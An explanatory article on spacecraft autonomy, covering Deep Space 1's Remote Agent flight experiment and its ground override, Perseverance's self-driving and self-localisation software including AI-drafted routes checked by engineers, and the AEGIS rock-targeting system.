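| A traditional command sequence | People, command by command | Issues the commands as written |
| A finished plan | People, with or without a ground copy of the planner | Breaks tasks into commands and handles faults |
| Goals | The planner on board | Does the same, and requests a new plan if one fails |

Writing before the flight, Pell and colleagues described finer gradations of ground control. A mission profile could spell out one delicate activity in detail and leave the rest of the month vague. The ground could also overrule a diagnosis by declaring a device healthy or unusable. For example, if engineers saw signs that a data recorder was wearing out, they could mark it unusable for routine work and save it for an important observation. Deep Space 1 flew only a subset of this design.

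Such an update normally took effect in the next plan. To change the current one, operators had to order the executive to abandon it, go to standby and plan again, which could interrupt useful work. They also had to accept not knowing exactly what the spacecraft was doing at any moment, because the executive decided many details as it went. Pell and colleagues call this "a fundamental cultural change". To regain some predictability for the flight, the team ran a copy of the planner on the ground and prepared a file of predicted events so that the right engineers would be on duty.

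Taking back control was simple by comparison. A small conventional program, the Remote Agent Experiment (RAX) manager, carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software. It accepted three commands: start, stop and abort. When Remote Agent was not running, the manager discarded messages meant for it, so the other programs did not need to check its status.

A single command from the ground or from onboard fault protection could disable the whole experiment, even if Remote Agent was not working correctly. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, calls this arrangement a "safety net". According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, it did much to convince the people running Deep Space 1 that controllers could easily recover the spacecraft.

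### A test that kept shrinking

NASA originally planned Remote Agent as part of Deep Space 1's flight software, and its developers spent more than a year building it for that role. In March 1997 the project rebuilt the flight software on code from the Mars Pathfinder mission and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. Developing Remote Agent from 1995 to 1999 cost $8 million.

The team prepared two tests. The first, a 12-hour run to build confidence, would carry out a plan made on the ground without using the engine. The second, a 6-day run, would include onboard planning and about four days of thrusting.

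In March 1999, two months before the flight, the project added new restrictions. It allowed only about 12 hours of thrusting, because the probe had to stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July, and it worried about the thermal effects of switching the camera off after each use. The team compressed the 6-day run into two days. The scenario already included a simulated fault in which the camera's switch was stuck on, and the team left that fault active throughout so that Remote Agent could not turn the camera off.

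On 6 May, Deep Space 1 went into safe mode because of a separate problem, and recovery took about a week. The project also took back a later week to prepare for the asteroid. That left one week for Remote Agent, so the project agreed to skip the 12-hour test and go straight to the 2-day one. Nayak and colleagues take this as strong evidence of the project's confidence. It probably was, but the project also had little time left to fly the more important test any other way.

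### The flight

Data reached the ground at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, confirming that Remote Agent had started. The probe was about 96 million kilometres away, so its radio signals took a little over five minutes to arrive.

Minutes later the team had its first scare. A ground display, which plotted the depth of the planner's search against the number of options it had tried, showed the planner backtracking far more often than in a rehearsal the day before. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem from the one in rehearsal.

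Bernard and colleagues count this as an unplanned demonstration of robustness, which seems fair. They also admit that their own unease was "a surprising mirror" of critics' earlier objections to autonomy.

The simulated camera fault came next. Software injected false sensor readings to make the camera's switch appear stuck on, and Remote Agent had not been given the timing. Repeated attempts to turn the camera off failed, so the executive dropped the plan and the planner produced another that left the camera on and allowed for the power it used. Over the following hours, the spacecraft turned to its target asteroids, photographed them while out of contact with Earth, and started its ion engine.

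At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to stop. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's status report, explains that the part that issued commands was suspended while other parts kept running. The spacecraft was healthy, so controllers left the software on and collected data from it. This was possible partly because the executive still accepted low-level commands, even though its plan was stuck. At 4:10 p.m. they sent the command that ended the run. The team estimated that the run had met about 70% of the objectives.

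### The deadlock and the decision not to patch

By late afternoon the team had found the cause, an error in how the executive's threads waited for each other. Threads are parts of a program that take turns on the processor. Havelund and colleagues had found an error of exactly the same form in another part of the executive in 1997, and their description of it shows how such a failure happens.

A thread checks for new events and, if there are none, sleeps until one wakes it. The thread must check and go to sleep in a single step that nothing can interrupt, called a critical section. Otherwise, an event can arrive after the check but before the thread sleeps, and the thread will not wake to respond to it.

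In flight, a missing critical section caused a deadlock, in which two threads each waited for an event that only the other could provide. The deadlock depended on very precise timing. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), Nicola Muscettola of Ames said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it.

The team wrote a patch and designed a new 6-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and tested both overnight in about ten hours. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it had not been tested enough. The error was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it did.

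Flying with a known error was probably safer than making a hurried change to the executive. A second deadlock would have stopped the experiment again, but controllers had already dealt with one. The effects of a hurried change were harder to predict.

JPL's press release credits Remote Agent with much of this recovery and says the software "itself provided all the clues" to the fault. The validation report gives more of the credit to the engineers, who saw from the telemetry (the status data sent to Earth) that Remote Agent was still running, ruled out a cancelled plan or a single lost command, and then found the error in the code. Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of development at Ames, told JPL that without onboard planning the ground would have needed days to make a new plan. That is plausible, since the team only had to change the scenario and its goals, and the planner filled in the rest.

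### Friday's run and the lost message

The 6-hour scenario ran on Friday 21 May, with three more simulated faults. An electronics unit stopped responding, and Remote Agent restored it with a reset. A sensor gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly identified the sensor as faulty, rather than the device it was measuring. A thruster then appeared to be stuck off. Livingstone could not determine which of two valves was at fault, but it recommended switching to another set of thrusters because that would solve the problem in either case.

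There was also an unplanned fault. While the ion engine was starting up, a message reporting the engine's state went missing between the flight software and Remote Agent. Without that confirmation, Remote Agent stopped commanding the startup. Nayak and colleagues call this the correct response, and it was, given the information Remote Agent had received. But its estimate of the engine's state was wrong from then on. The mismatch happened to be harmless, and the rest of the run went ahead.

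The team knew beforehand that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending each reading at regular intervals would have solved the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of an experiment. Nine months later, Bernard and colleagues reported that they still did not know why the message was lost.

### What "100%" covers

NASA announced that Remote Agent had met 100% of its objectives. This is true of the 13 objectives the team had agreed with the project. For example, the planner had to generate plans on board and replan after a failure. The executive had to recognise that a plan had failed, and Livingstone had to detect a fault and help to recover from it. Each objective was a capability, and the software had to demonstrate it only once. None of the objectives set a failure rate or included a comparison with human operators.

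No item sets a duration either, although Bernard and colleagues describe the main aim as commanding a spacecraft "for an extended period of time". According to JPL's release, the first run lasted 29 hours and the second six. But the executive was already stuck by 7 a.m. on Tuesday, so it carried out plans for at most 20 hours of the first run. Adding Friday's six hours gives about 26, a sixth of the six and a half days the team originally planned.

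Remote Agent's scope was also narrow. It commanded the ion engine, the camera, the navigation and attitude control software and a set of power switches, while conventional software handled everything else. The planner could turn the spacecraft only in ways that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. Livingstone modeled some of the power and data equipment only so that it could request an end to the experiment if something out of scope went wrong.

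All four of the faults Remote Agent handled were simulated. This was reasonable, since a mission cannot wait for its hardware to fail, and Remote Agent received no warning of them. But the team had chosen those faults and rehearsed them on the ground for months. The only two real faults that week, the deadlock and the lost message, were software problems. Livingstone could not diagnose them because its models described hardware such as switches, valves and thrusters.

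Even so, the flight resolved doubts about the planner. Mission staff had trusted it least of the three main programs, but it produced working plans throughout, including one for a problem that had not come up in rehearsal. The failure came from the executive, whose job of issuing commands had seemed much more familiar. Bernard and colleagues call the planner's performance an "existence proof", which is a fair description. It shows that a spacecraft can be run from goals, but gives little evidence of how reliably.

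### The team's own lessons

The team had focused its testing on the models, assuming this would also exercise the reasoning programs underneath. That approach works for code that has run unchanged for years, but parts of the executive were new. The deadlock led the team to conclude that the reasoning programs need thorough checks of their own, including mathematical ones, and that the effort is worthwhile because later missions can reuse the programs.

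The report calls writing the mission profile "a black art" that only one or two people on the team could practise, even though goals are supposed to make commanding easier. Specialists in each reasoning program had written the models, so anyone who wanted to know how Remote Agent handled the camera had to ask three people. The team recommended simpler tools that would let spacecraft engineers write the models themselves, and groups organised around parts of the spacecraft.

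In both anomalies, Remote Agent sent a short message for each significant event, which helped the team narrow down the causes quickly. However, one ground display built its picture of the plan from successive messages and could not handle gaps, so it showed the wrong state when some messages failed to arrive. A display like that can mislead operators even when the software they are supervising is working properly.

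The hardest problem was specifying the limits within which Remote Agent was certain to act correctly, because Bernard and colleagues found that no method yet existed for describing how it would behave in new situations. Small changes to a model could also have unexpected effects elsewhere, so each change needed laborious checks. Sometimes the team left a known weakness in the model and wrote a flight rule to keep the spacecraft out of the situation that would expose it.

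## How does a Mars rover drive itself, and what do its drivers still decide?

A Mars rover drives itself by photographing the ground ahead, turning the pictures into a map and choosing a path a few metres long. After moving a short way, it takes new pictures and plans again. NASA calls the software AutoNav, a name shared by the program that worked out the Deep Space 1 probe's position in space. People on Earth choose the rover's destination and general route, mark places to avoid, and set limits on tilt, wheel slip and driving time.

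The rover has to plan the details of its path itself because the people who draw its route cannot see most of the rocks along it. In *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues describe planning routes on orbital images in which each pixel typically covers 30 to 60 centimetres, so a rock that the rover must steer around may fill a single pixel.

### From two pictures to a path

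Perseverance carries a pair of navigation cameras side by side on its mast. Software finds the same point on the ground in the left and right pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, called the disparity, is larger for near objects than for distant ones, and it gives the distance:

distance = focal length × camera separation ÷ disparity

The focal length and the disparity are both in pixels. Suppose the cameras are 40 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A rock that shifts by 80 pixels is 5 metres away, and one that shifts by 40 pixels is 10 metres away. If the software gets the match wrong by one pixel, it misplaces the near rock by about 6 centimetres and the far one by about 25. The map is therefore least reliable far from the rover, which is one reason to keep taking new pictures.

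The software combines many such measurements into a height map, a grid of ground heights. From this it makes a cost map, which marks difficult or forbidden ground. According to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*, the newest version can detect hazards up to 50 feet (15 metres) ahead.

IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance then assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of its position, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and ground roughness. A longer path over smooth ground can therefore rank above a shorter one over rubble.

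The software checks the highest-ranked paths for collisions and sends the rover along one that passes. Perseverance takes about one pair of pictures per metre, so it usually drives only the beginning of a path before a newer plan replaces it. If the software finds no safe path towards the goal, it ends the drive, and the rover waits for instructions.

### Checking that the rover fits

The hardest part of this calculation is working out whether the wheels and body would clear the ground. Perseverance has six wheels on a jointed suspension, so when one wheel climbs a rock, the body tilts and its clearance changes. Calculating exactly how the rover would settle at every point on 1,700 paths would take too long on its processor. IEEE Spectrum compares that processor to the one in an iMac G3, a home computer from the late 1990s.

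Perseverance's path-planning program, Enhanced Navigation or ENav, reduces computation by ranking the paths first and running its computationally demanding collision check, ACE (for "approximate clearance estimation"), on only a handful of the best. ACE takes the highest and lowest ground that each wheel might touch and calculates the worst tilt and smallest clearance that could result, which takes less work than calculating the rover's exact posture. A path passes if even the worst case is within the limits.

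Suppose the rover's belly is 60 centimetres above the ground under its wheels, and a path crosses a 35-centimetre rock. On flat ground, the belly would clear the rock by 25 centimetres. But if the wheels might drop into dips 10 centimetres deep, the clearance could shrink to 15. If the rover needs at least 20 centimetres of clearance, ACE would reject the path, even though the wheels might well miss the dips.

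This caution protects the rover but stops the software from crossing some ground that a careful human driver could cross. Rankin and colleagues report that AutoNav takes longer detours and sometimes makes no progress among dense rocks or where poor stereo matches leave gaps in the map. Sand can cause such gaps.

### Thinking while driving

Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity all stopped for about two minutes at each step of an autonomous drive while their computers processed pictures. Perseverance usually doesn't need to stop. It has a second computer that matched pictures to a map during landing, which JPL now uses full-time for navigation. A programmable chip in this computer does the stereo matching, while the main computer runs the rest of the rover.

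JPL calls this "thinking while driving" because the software plans the next stretch while the rover is moving. Hiro Ono, a JPL engineer who helped develop ENav, told IEEE Spectrum that the rover still sometimes has to stop when it cannot find a safe path quickly.

The wheel motors now limit the rover's speed more than its computers do. Their gears, which engineers chose for climbing, allow at most 4.2 centimetres a second, or about 150 metres an hour. Its average speed is much lower, partly because the rover stops to steer and to check its heading.

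### Visual odometry and slip

Counting wheel turns is a poor way to measure distance on sand, where wheels can spin without moving the rover. Perseverance therefore uses visual odometry, which tracks features such as small stones from one set of pictures to the next and calculates how far the rover has actually moved. Comparing the two distances gives the slip:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels turned)

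If the wheels turn far enough to cover a metre but the pictures show only 40 centimetres of movement, the slip is 60%. That was the limit that stopped Perseverance at the sand ripple on sol 548. High slip can mean that a rover is digging itself in, as Spirit eventually did.

The method needs features on the ground to track. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method has worked 99.83% of the time on Perseverance, but that 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total up to December 2025, happened on one 75-metre stretch of bland ground near the top of the crater rim. Those figures imply about 80 failures in nearly 48,000 attempts. The method can therefore fail repeatedly in one place despite a high average success rate. Featureless ground also contributed to the accident on the last flight of Ingenuity, the helicopter that travelled with the rover.

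Visual odometry failures ended two drives early. For the next drive, on sol 1347, rover planners switched off the usual response to these failures and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They accepted this because the ground there had proved firm and, according to its design specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The failures continued for 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible features.

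The rover also has to track which way it is facing. Its gyroscopes drift, so it corrects its heading estimate by photographing the Sun. Planners used to schedule most of these corrections by hand, but since 2022 the rover has been able to detect when it needs one during a long drive and pause to make it.

### What people set before a drive

Rover planners and scientists choose the destination and draw a route on orbital maps, often weeks in advance. The planners on shift may depart from this route if the rover's safety requires it. They place waypoints along the route. During a long drive in 2022, these were at most about 120 metres apart. AutoNav decides how to get from each waypoint to the next.

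When planners have fresh pictures from the rover, they usually draw the first part of the path themselves, up to about 30 metres, because they can see that ground well enough to judge it and they know exactly where the rover is. AutoNav takes over beyond that.

Planners also draw keep-out zones, which the rover may not enter. AutoNav assesses only the shape of the ground. According to NASA, it detects large rocks and steep slopes well but does not recognise sand and similar hazards, so people have to mark them. They also mark things the rover could drive over but shouldn't, such as the sample tubes it has left on the ground or a rock that scientists want to study.

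For each leg, planners choose a drive mode that determines what the rover does with its own map. Maimone and colleagues report the distance driven in each mode up to sol 1710 (December 2025), when the rover had covered just over 42 kilometres.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Plans its own path around obstacles and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75% |
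| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops if it detects an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Avoid keep-out zones | Steers around marked zones only | 0 m | 0% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth without acting on its own terrain map | 9,911 m | 23% |

The same paper gives the widely quoted statistic that the rover has done "over 90%" of its driving autonomously, but the table shows that it planned its own path for only 75% of the distance. The higher figure probably includes driving in which the rover mapped the ground while following a path drawn on Earth. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes the 90% as distance on which the rover used AutoNav "to evaluate the terrain", and Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* uses similar words for an earlier figure, 88% of the first 17.7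 kilometres. The 75% figure is the better measure of how much of the path the rover chose itself.

### Limits on time, tilt and slip

A rover usually runs out of driving time before terrain stops it. It normally has to stand still for radio contact. Its motors must be warm before it starts, which rules out the early morning. The Sun must also be high enough to stay out of the cameras' wide field of view, because glare produces false features in the map. During the 2022 campaign, these constraints limited driving to at most four and a quarter hours per sol.

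The tilt limit has restricted AutoNav more. Perseverance landed with a 16-degree limit for autonomous driving, which engineers had based on the worst results from a Curiosity test rover in pure sand. That was enough for nearly all of the crater floor. But from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the rover could not use AutoNav because the slopes were too steep, the rocks too dense, or both.

JPL formed a group to adapt the software to this harder ground. The group ran many simulated drives to check that a higher tilt limit would not harm overall performance, and changed other settings and parts of the code. Verma (2026) reports in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the tilt limit is now 24 degrees and that the team has reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly to 20 centimetres. The rover could climb as well in March 2024 as it can now, so much of its later independence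 came from people relaxing limits that had proved too strict.

Engineers could not relax all the restrictions at once. They had removed some wheel motors from the ground test rover for wear tests, so it could not complete its driving tests before the new driving software started running on Mars in August 2025. The project kept the untested features switched off until engineers had checked them.

A higher slip limit does not help if the wheels have no grip. In autumn 2024, the rover began to climb the crater rim on a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that had looked easy to planners. The ground was much looser than they expected, and many drives ended early even with higher slip limits. The planners sent the rover towards an area where rocks showed through the surface and had it drive across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both, and it reached the top. At another site on the rim, slip exceeded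 94%, and the science team abandoned the site and sent the rover elsewhere.

After each drive, an analyst on Earth decides whether the rover may drive again. The analyst also reviews AutoNav's choices, since an odd detour may mean that a setting needs to change. The rover doesn't send all its pictures home, so the team normally retrieves one pair in five, plus the last few from each drive.

### Why earlier rovers seldom drove themselves

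Every NASA Mars rover has had some ability to drive itself. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) says Sojourner, the first, had to stop every 13 centimetres to assess the ground. Spirit and Opportunity could move half a metre between stops. The third and fourth columns of the table below show how much more of the ground each rover could measure and how long it had to pause. The last column gives the share of driving that JPL or IEEE Spectrum describes as autonomous.

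| Rover | Landed | Measurement points or stereo pixels per step | Pause per step | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 20 | Not known | Not given |
| Spirit and Opportunity | 2004 | 10,000–50,000 | About 2 minutes | About 5% |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 40,000–200,000 | About 2 minutes | 6.2% |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 240,000–1,200,000 | Usually none, unless steering | About 90% |

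On Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, planners mostly used AutoNav to extend a drive. They chose the path across ground they could see in the rover's pictures, then let the software add some tens of metres. AutoNav paused for two minutes at every step, so using it for the whole drive would have wasted much of the day.

Early in Curiosity's mission, small, sharp rocks began to punch holes in its wheels, and project manager Jennifer Trosper told JPL that the rover's AutoNav did not avoid them. A rock can be low enough to drive over and still sharp enough to pierce a wheel, so a program that checks for tall obstacles and steep slopes will classify it as safe. The mission relied mostly on people, who could choose routes with fewer of these rocks. Rankin and colleagues write that Curiosity's science priorities also limited its use of AutoNav. By April 2022, after almost ten years on Mars, the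 rover had driven only 1,117 metres with AutoNav.

JPL gave Perseverance tougher wheels, with 48 gently curved treads instead of Curiosity's 24 chevron-shaped ones. The difference between the two rovers' percentages also reflects these better wheels, as well as different ground and scientific plans, and nobody has driven both rovers over the same route to separate these causes.

A high percentage of autonomous driving can also consist of short drives. China's Zhurong rover, which landed in 2021, did more than 40% of its driving autonomously over roughly its first kilometre, but Rankin and colleagues report that its longest autonomous drive in a single sol was 15 metres.

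### How well Perseverance has driven

The best-documented test of AutoNav is the Rapid Traverse Campaign of March and April 2022. The science team wanted to reach an ancient river delta 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line. Sand ripples and rocky outcrops lay in between, so the planners drew a 4.8-kilometre route around them. They expected AutoNav to cover 200 to 250 metres a sol on the longer route, but often less than 50 on the direct one.

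The rover drove 5,063 metres in 24 drives over 31 sols, and AutoNav planned 4,802 metres of this, or 94.8%. Planners had forecast 22 drives but planned 27. A problem with a simulation tool on the ground kept one from being sent, and a software reset during a drive on sol 390 prevented two more. Of the 24 drives, 22 continued until their allotted time ran out.

The 94.8% is a very good result for AutoNav, but people had picked a fairly easy route that suited it and cut back most of the scientific work so that the whole team could give priority to driving.

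Some of the gain came from a way to plan drives without up-to-date information. The rover saves the number of its current leg in memory that survives the overnight shutdown. Planners can therefore resend the same route with extra waypoints at the end, and the rover resumes where it stopped. It covered its 699.9 metres over sols 407 to 409 this way.

Perseverance faced a harder test in the summer of 2023, when it crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. It drove 759 metres on a route that measured 520 metres in straight lines and included two stops at boulders for the scientists. Much of the extra distance came from AutoNav steering around rocks that the orbital images had not shown. Tyler Del Sesto, who had worked on the software for seven years, told JPL that the crossing took six sols of autonomous driving and that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more sols. His figure for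 Curiosity is an informed estimate that JPL had no way to test.

IEEE Spectrum's comparison of autonomous driving, about 90% for Perseverance and 6.2% for Curiosity, comes from *Enhanced Autonomous Navigation on the Perseverance Mars Rover*, a November 2025 paper by Toupet, Ono and colleagues. It covers the period up to 28 October 2024. On 3 April 2023, its best day for autonomous driving in that period, Perseverance drove 348 metres, 332 of them by itself. Opportunity's longest autonomous drive in a sol was 109 metres.

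Perseverance beat its own record on 19 June 2025 with a drive of 411.7 metres, 403 of them in the mode that avoids all obstacles. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives the time as about 4 hours and 24 minutes, or 94 metres an hour, which is barely faster than the rover's average for autonomous driving. The record came mainly from a longer driving day. The team scheduled the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm, and used the slope of the ground to work out how late the rover could drive before the Sun entered the cameras' view.

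On 11 October 2026, Perseverance's total driving distance reached 45.22 kilometres, passing Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometres for driving on another world. Perseverance took five and a half years to drive that far, compared with almost 15 for Opportunity. JPL gives much of the credit to AutoNav, which seems right, but the record also depended on motors and wheels that lasted well beyond the 20 kilometres the rover was designed to drive. Engineers have since tested its motors for a planned lifetime of 100 kilometres.

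### Finding itself on the map

Visual odometry measures each movement well, but small errors add up. *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* reports that after a long drive, the rover's estimate of its position may be off by more than 100 feet (about 30 metres). The rover can still avoid rocks, because it sees them directly. It has more trouble with keep-out zones, because people draw them on an orbital map and the rover cannot tell exactly where it is on that map.

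AutoNav stays further away from each zone as the rover's position becomes less certain. If two zones are 30 metres apart and the position is uncertain by 5 metres in any direction, the rover can use the middle 20 metres of the gap. At 15 metres of uncertainty, AutoNav treats the gap as closed, even if the rover is facing straight down the middle.

This happened on sol 385, during the Rapid Traverse Campaign. Planners had blocked off two crater rims to keep the rover out of the craters, and the route ran between them. After 470 metres of driving in a three-sol plan, AutoNav could no longer find a path that was certain to avoid both zones, and the rover stopped. The planners had expected this. They compared new pictures with the orbital map, corrected the rover's position and sent it through the gap.

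Perseverance can now make that correction itself. Its software takes five pairs of pictures, combines them into a view from above and matches that view to an orbital map stored on board. The comparison takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. Before using it on Mars, engineers tested it on pictures from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time.

The program runs on a commercial chip that came with the equipment for communicating with Ingenuity. The chip is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main processors, but it is not hardened against radiation. Engineers found at least 46 faulty bits in its memory and wrote software to keep programs away from the faulty areas. The rover also does the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres.

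The rover needed this safeguard on 2 February 2026, when it first used the full system after a 159-metre autonomous drive. The first attempt failed a memory check. The next two gave identical results, so the rover accepted the new position. A second test two weeks later also succeeded. Maimone and colleagues say the new ability should allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan. People still supply the map and the keep-out zones, but the rover no longer has to wait for them to send its position.

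### Two routes drawn by an AI model

For the drives of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints, a job rover planners usually do. AutoNav still drove the rover between waypoints.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the models received the same kinds of data that human planners use, including high-resolution orbital images and measurements of the ground's slope. They identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

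For the simulation, the engineers checked more than 500,000 values from a virtual copy of the rover to confirm that the commands would work with the rover's flight software. Ground-level pictures showed details missing from the models, which led to the minor changes that Buntz reported.

People corrected and approved the AI's route, so JPL's claim that the AI planned it "without the input of human route planners" is fair only for the first draft. ScienceAlert's headline, *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control for Two Days*, is more misleading, because AutoNav took over only once the waypoints were set, according to the article itself. Perseverance had been driving between waypoints that way since 2021. The second drive took two and a half hours at about 98 metres an hour, close to the rover's usual AutoNav speed.

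The models could reduce the planners' work. Vandi Verma, the chief engineer for robotic operations, told JPL that such tools could help rovers drive for kilometres "while minimizing operator workload". JPL's announcement does not include the time the engineers spent preparing the data and checking the routes, so readers cannot tell from it how much work the models saved.

Two successful drives are also weak evidence of how reliable the models are. If a model drew a bad route half the time, it would still have a one-in-four chance of drawing two good ones in a row. Because engineers checked and adjusted both routes first, the drives tested the models and the engineers together. A better test would count how often planners had to change the models' routes, and how seriously, over many drives on different kinds of ground. In October 2026, Verma said the team was still exploring this kind of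 help with routes.

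## How does a rover choose rocks to study?

Curiosity and Perseverance can use a JPL program called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) to choose rocks to study. Scientists on Earth describe the kind of rock they want, such as large, light-coloured ones. After a drive, the rover photographs its surroundings and AEGIS picks out the rocks that best fit the description. The rover then fires a laser at one or two of them to find out which chemical elements they contain.

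The laser is part of an instrument on the rover's mast, called ChemCam on Curiosity and SuperCam on Perseverance. Each pulse turns a speck of rock into glowing gas, and the colours of the light show which elements the rock contains. The laser works on rocks up to about 7 metres away, but it has to be aimed carefully. Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that ChemCam's laser spot is 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres wide.

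To aim the laser, people on Earth need a picture taken from the rover's current position. After a drive, that picture usually arrives shortly before the next planning session, so the rover can have hours of daylight and power before anyone can pick a rock for the laser. It can take panoramas and pictures of the sky in the meantime, since those don't need fine aim.

Curiosity's team used to fill some of this time with "blind" shots, fired at a preset angle regardless of what was there. In JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017), Raymond Francis, who led AEGIS's engineering on Curiosity, says half of these shots hit soil, which interests the scientists much less than rock.

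### From a picture to a measurement

The rover first takes a stereo picture with its navigation cameras, in a direction the team chose beforehand. A program called Rockster searches the picture for sharp changes in brightness, which often mark the edge of a rock. Soil and shadows break these edges into fragments, so Rockster joins fragments whose ends are near each other and keeps the outlines that form closed loops. Because it uses brightness, it can find outcrop (bedrock exposed at the surface) even where the rock is level with the soil around it.

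AEGIS then measures each outline. Brightness is the average brightness of the pixels inside it, and size can be its area or the largest circle that fits inside. Shape includes elongation and ruggedness, and AEGIS calculates ruggedness as the perimeter squared divided by the area. On Curiosity and Perseverance, the stereo picture also gives the distance to the rock. These measurements are only a rough guide to geology, since a shadow can make a light rock look dark.

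Next, AEGIS removes candidates that the laser could not measure properly, such as those out of range or too small for the planned grid of laser points. It ranks the rest by how well they match the scientists' description, which the team calls a profile or target signature. For each top-ranked candidate, AEGIS finds the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the candidate's outline. The instrument then measures a grid of points around that centre, using settings that people have chosen.

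The whole process typically takes 4 to 8 minutes on Curiosity, which has a 133-megahertz processor and allows AEGIS only 16 megabytes of memory. An ordinary desktop computer could analyse a typical picture in less than a second, according to *Developing Autonomous Science Technology for the MSL Rover Mission* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2015). The rover's results still often reach Earth in time for the next planning session.

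### How the profile decides the result

The simplest version of the ranking ran on Opportunity, whose commands had room for only two properties. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, give the rule, which in plain terms is:

score = ± first property ± (weight × second property)

A plus sign favours high values, and a minus sign favours low ones. The weight, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second property counts.

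Suppose a picture contains three rocks, each rated from 0 to 1 for size and brightness. Both profiles below give the second property a weight of 0.5. All the values are invented.

| Rock | Size | Brightness | Profile 1: light, then large | Profile 2: large, then dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.40 = 0.70 | 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.25 = **1.15** | 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 |
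| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.3 − 0.10 = 0.20 |

Rock B ranks first under one profile and last under the other, in the same image. Rock C might be a meteorite, but AEGIS would not select it under either profile, because neither is set to favor small, dark rocks.

Scientists can change the profile for every run, but they often don't need to. Perseverance has used a default profile, which favours light-toned outcrop, for long periods and on several kinds of ground.

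### Correcting a human's aim

AEGIS has a second mode for targets that people have already picked. Some of the most interesting features on Mars are mineral veins less than 5 millimetres wide, and the mast that points the instrument is typically off by about 2 milliradians, or a tenth of a degree. At 5 metres, that is an error of 1 centimetre, enough to miss the vein. Correcting the aim from Earth could take several days, because each attempt needs a new picture and new commands.

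In this mode, the rover points where the team told it to and takes a close-up through the instrument's telescope. AEGIS searches the close-up for the feature the team described, often a bright vein, and shifts the aim to centre the grid of laser points on it. This adds 90 to 100 seconds to the measurement.

Francis calls it "pointing insurance". The team used it only twice in the first year. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) reports that it had improved the aim every time up to then, though probably over few runs.

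### First runs on Opportunity

JPL sent AEGIS to Opportunity in December 2009, where it aimed a camera instead of a laser. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues list its first 16 runs. In ten of them, all or nearly all the candidates it reported were rocks. Three runs ended without a target, two because the picture showed mainly soil and one because AEGIS reached its time limit.

In the other three runs, AEGIS picked the wrong targets. In one, it chose the rover's own wheel tracks after a drive had ended early in an unexpected place. In another, it chose cables on the rover's deck that stuck out slightly beyond the area it was set to ignore. In the third, it chose a false target near the horizon, after the team had allowed it to consider very small objects. All three pictures showed mainly soil. AEGIS always picks the top-ranked candidate unless its filters remove them all, so it is most likely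 to choose badly when there are few good targets in view. The team later changed the settings to prevent similar errors.

### Keeping the laser off the rover

Unlike taking a photograph, firing SuperCam's laser at a cable might damage it. The laser typically fires 300 times at each target and leaves small pits even in the titanium plate used to calibrate it. The telescope also must not point at the Sun, because sunlight passing through it could damage the instruments.

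AEGIS therefore rules out any target on or too near the rover, using a model of where the arm and suspension are. The whole grid of laser points has to be clear of the rover, not just the centre of the target. AEGIS also rules out directions too close to the Sun, and ground controllers can restrict it to a given range of angles. If the arm or wheels move after AEGIS has chosen a target, the rover cancels the measurement, since the arm might now be in the way.

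The rover's ordinary flight software rechecks every command, whether it comes from AEGIS or from people, and rejects unsafe ones. A rejection protects the hardware but loses the observation, so AEGIS makes its own checks first. According to JPL, AEGIS had never triggered a rejection on Perseverance as of May 2026.

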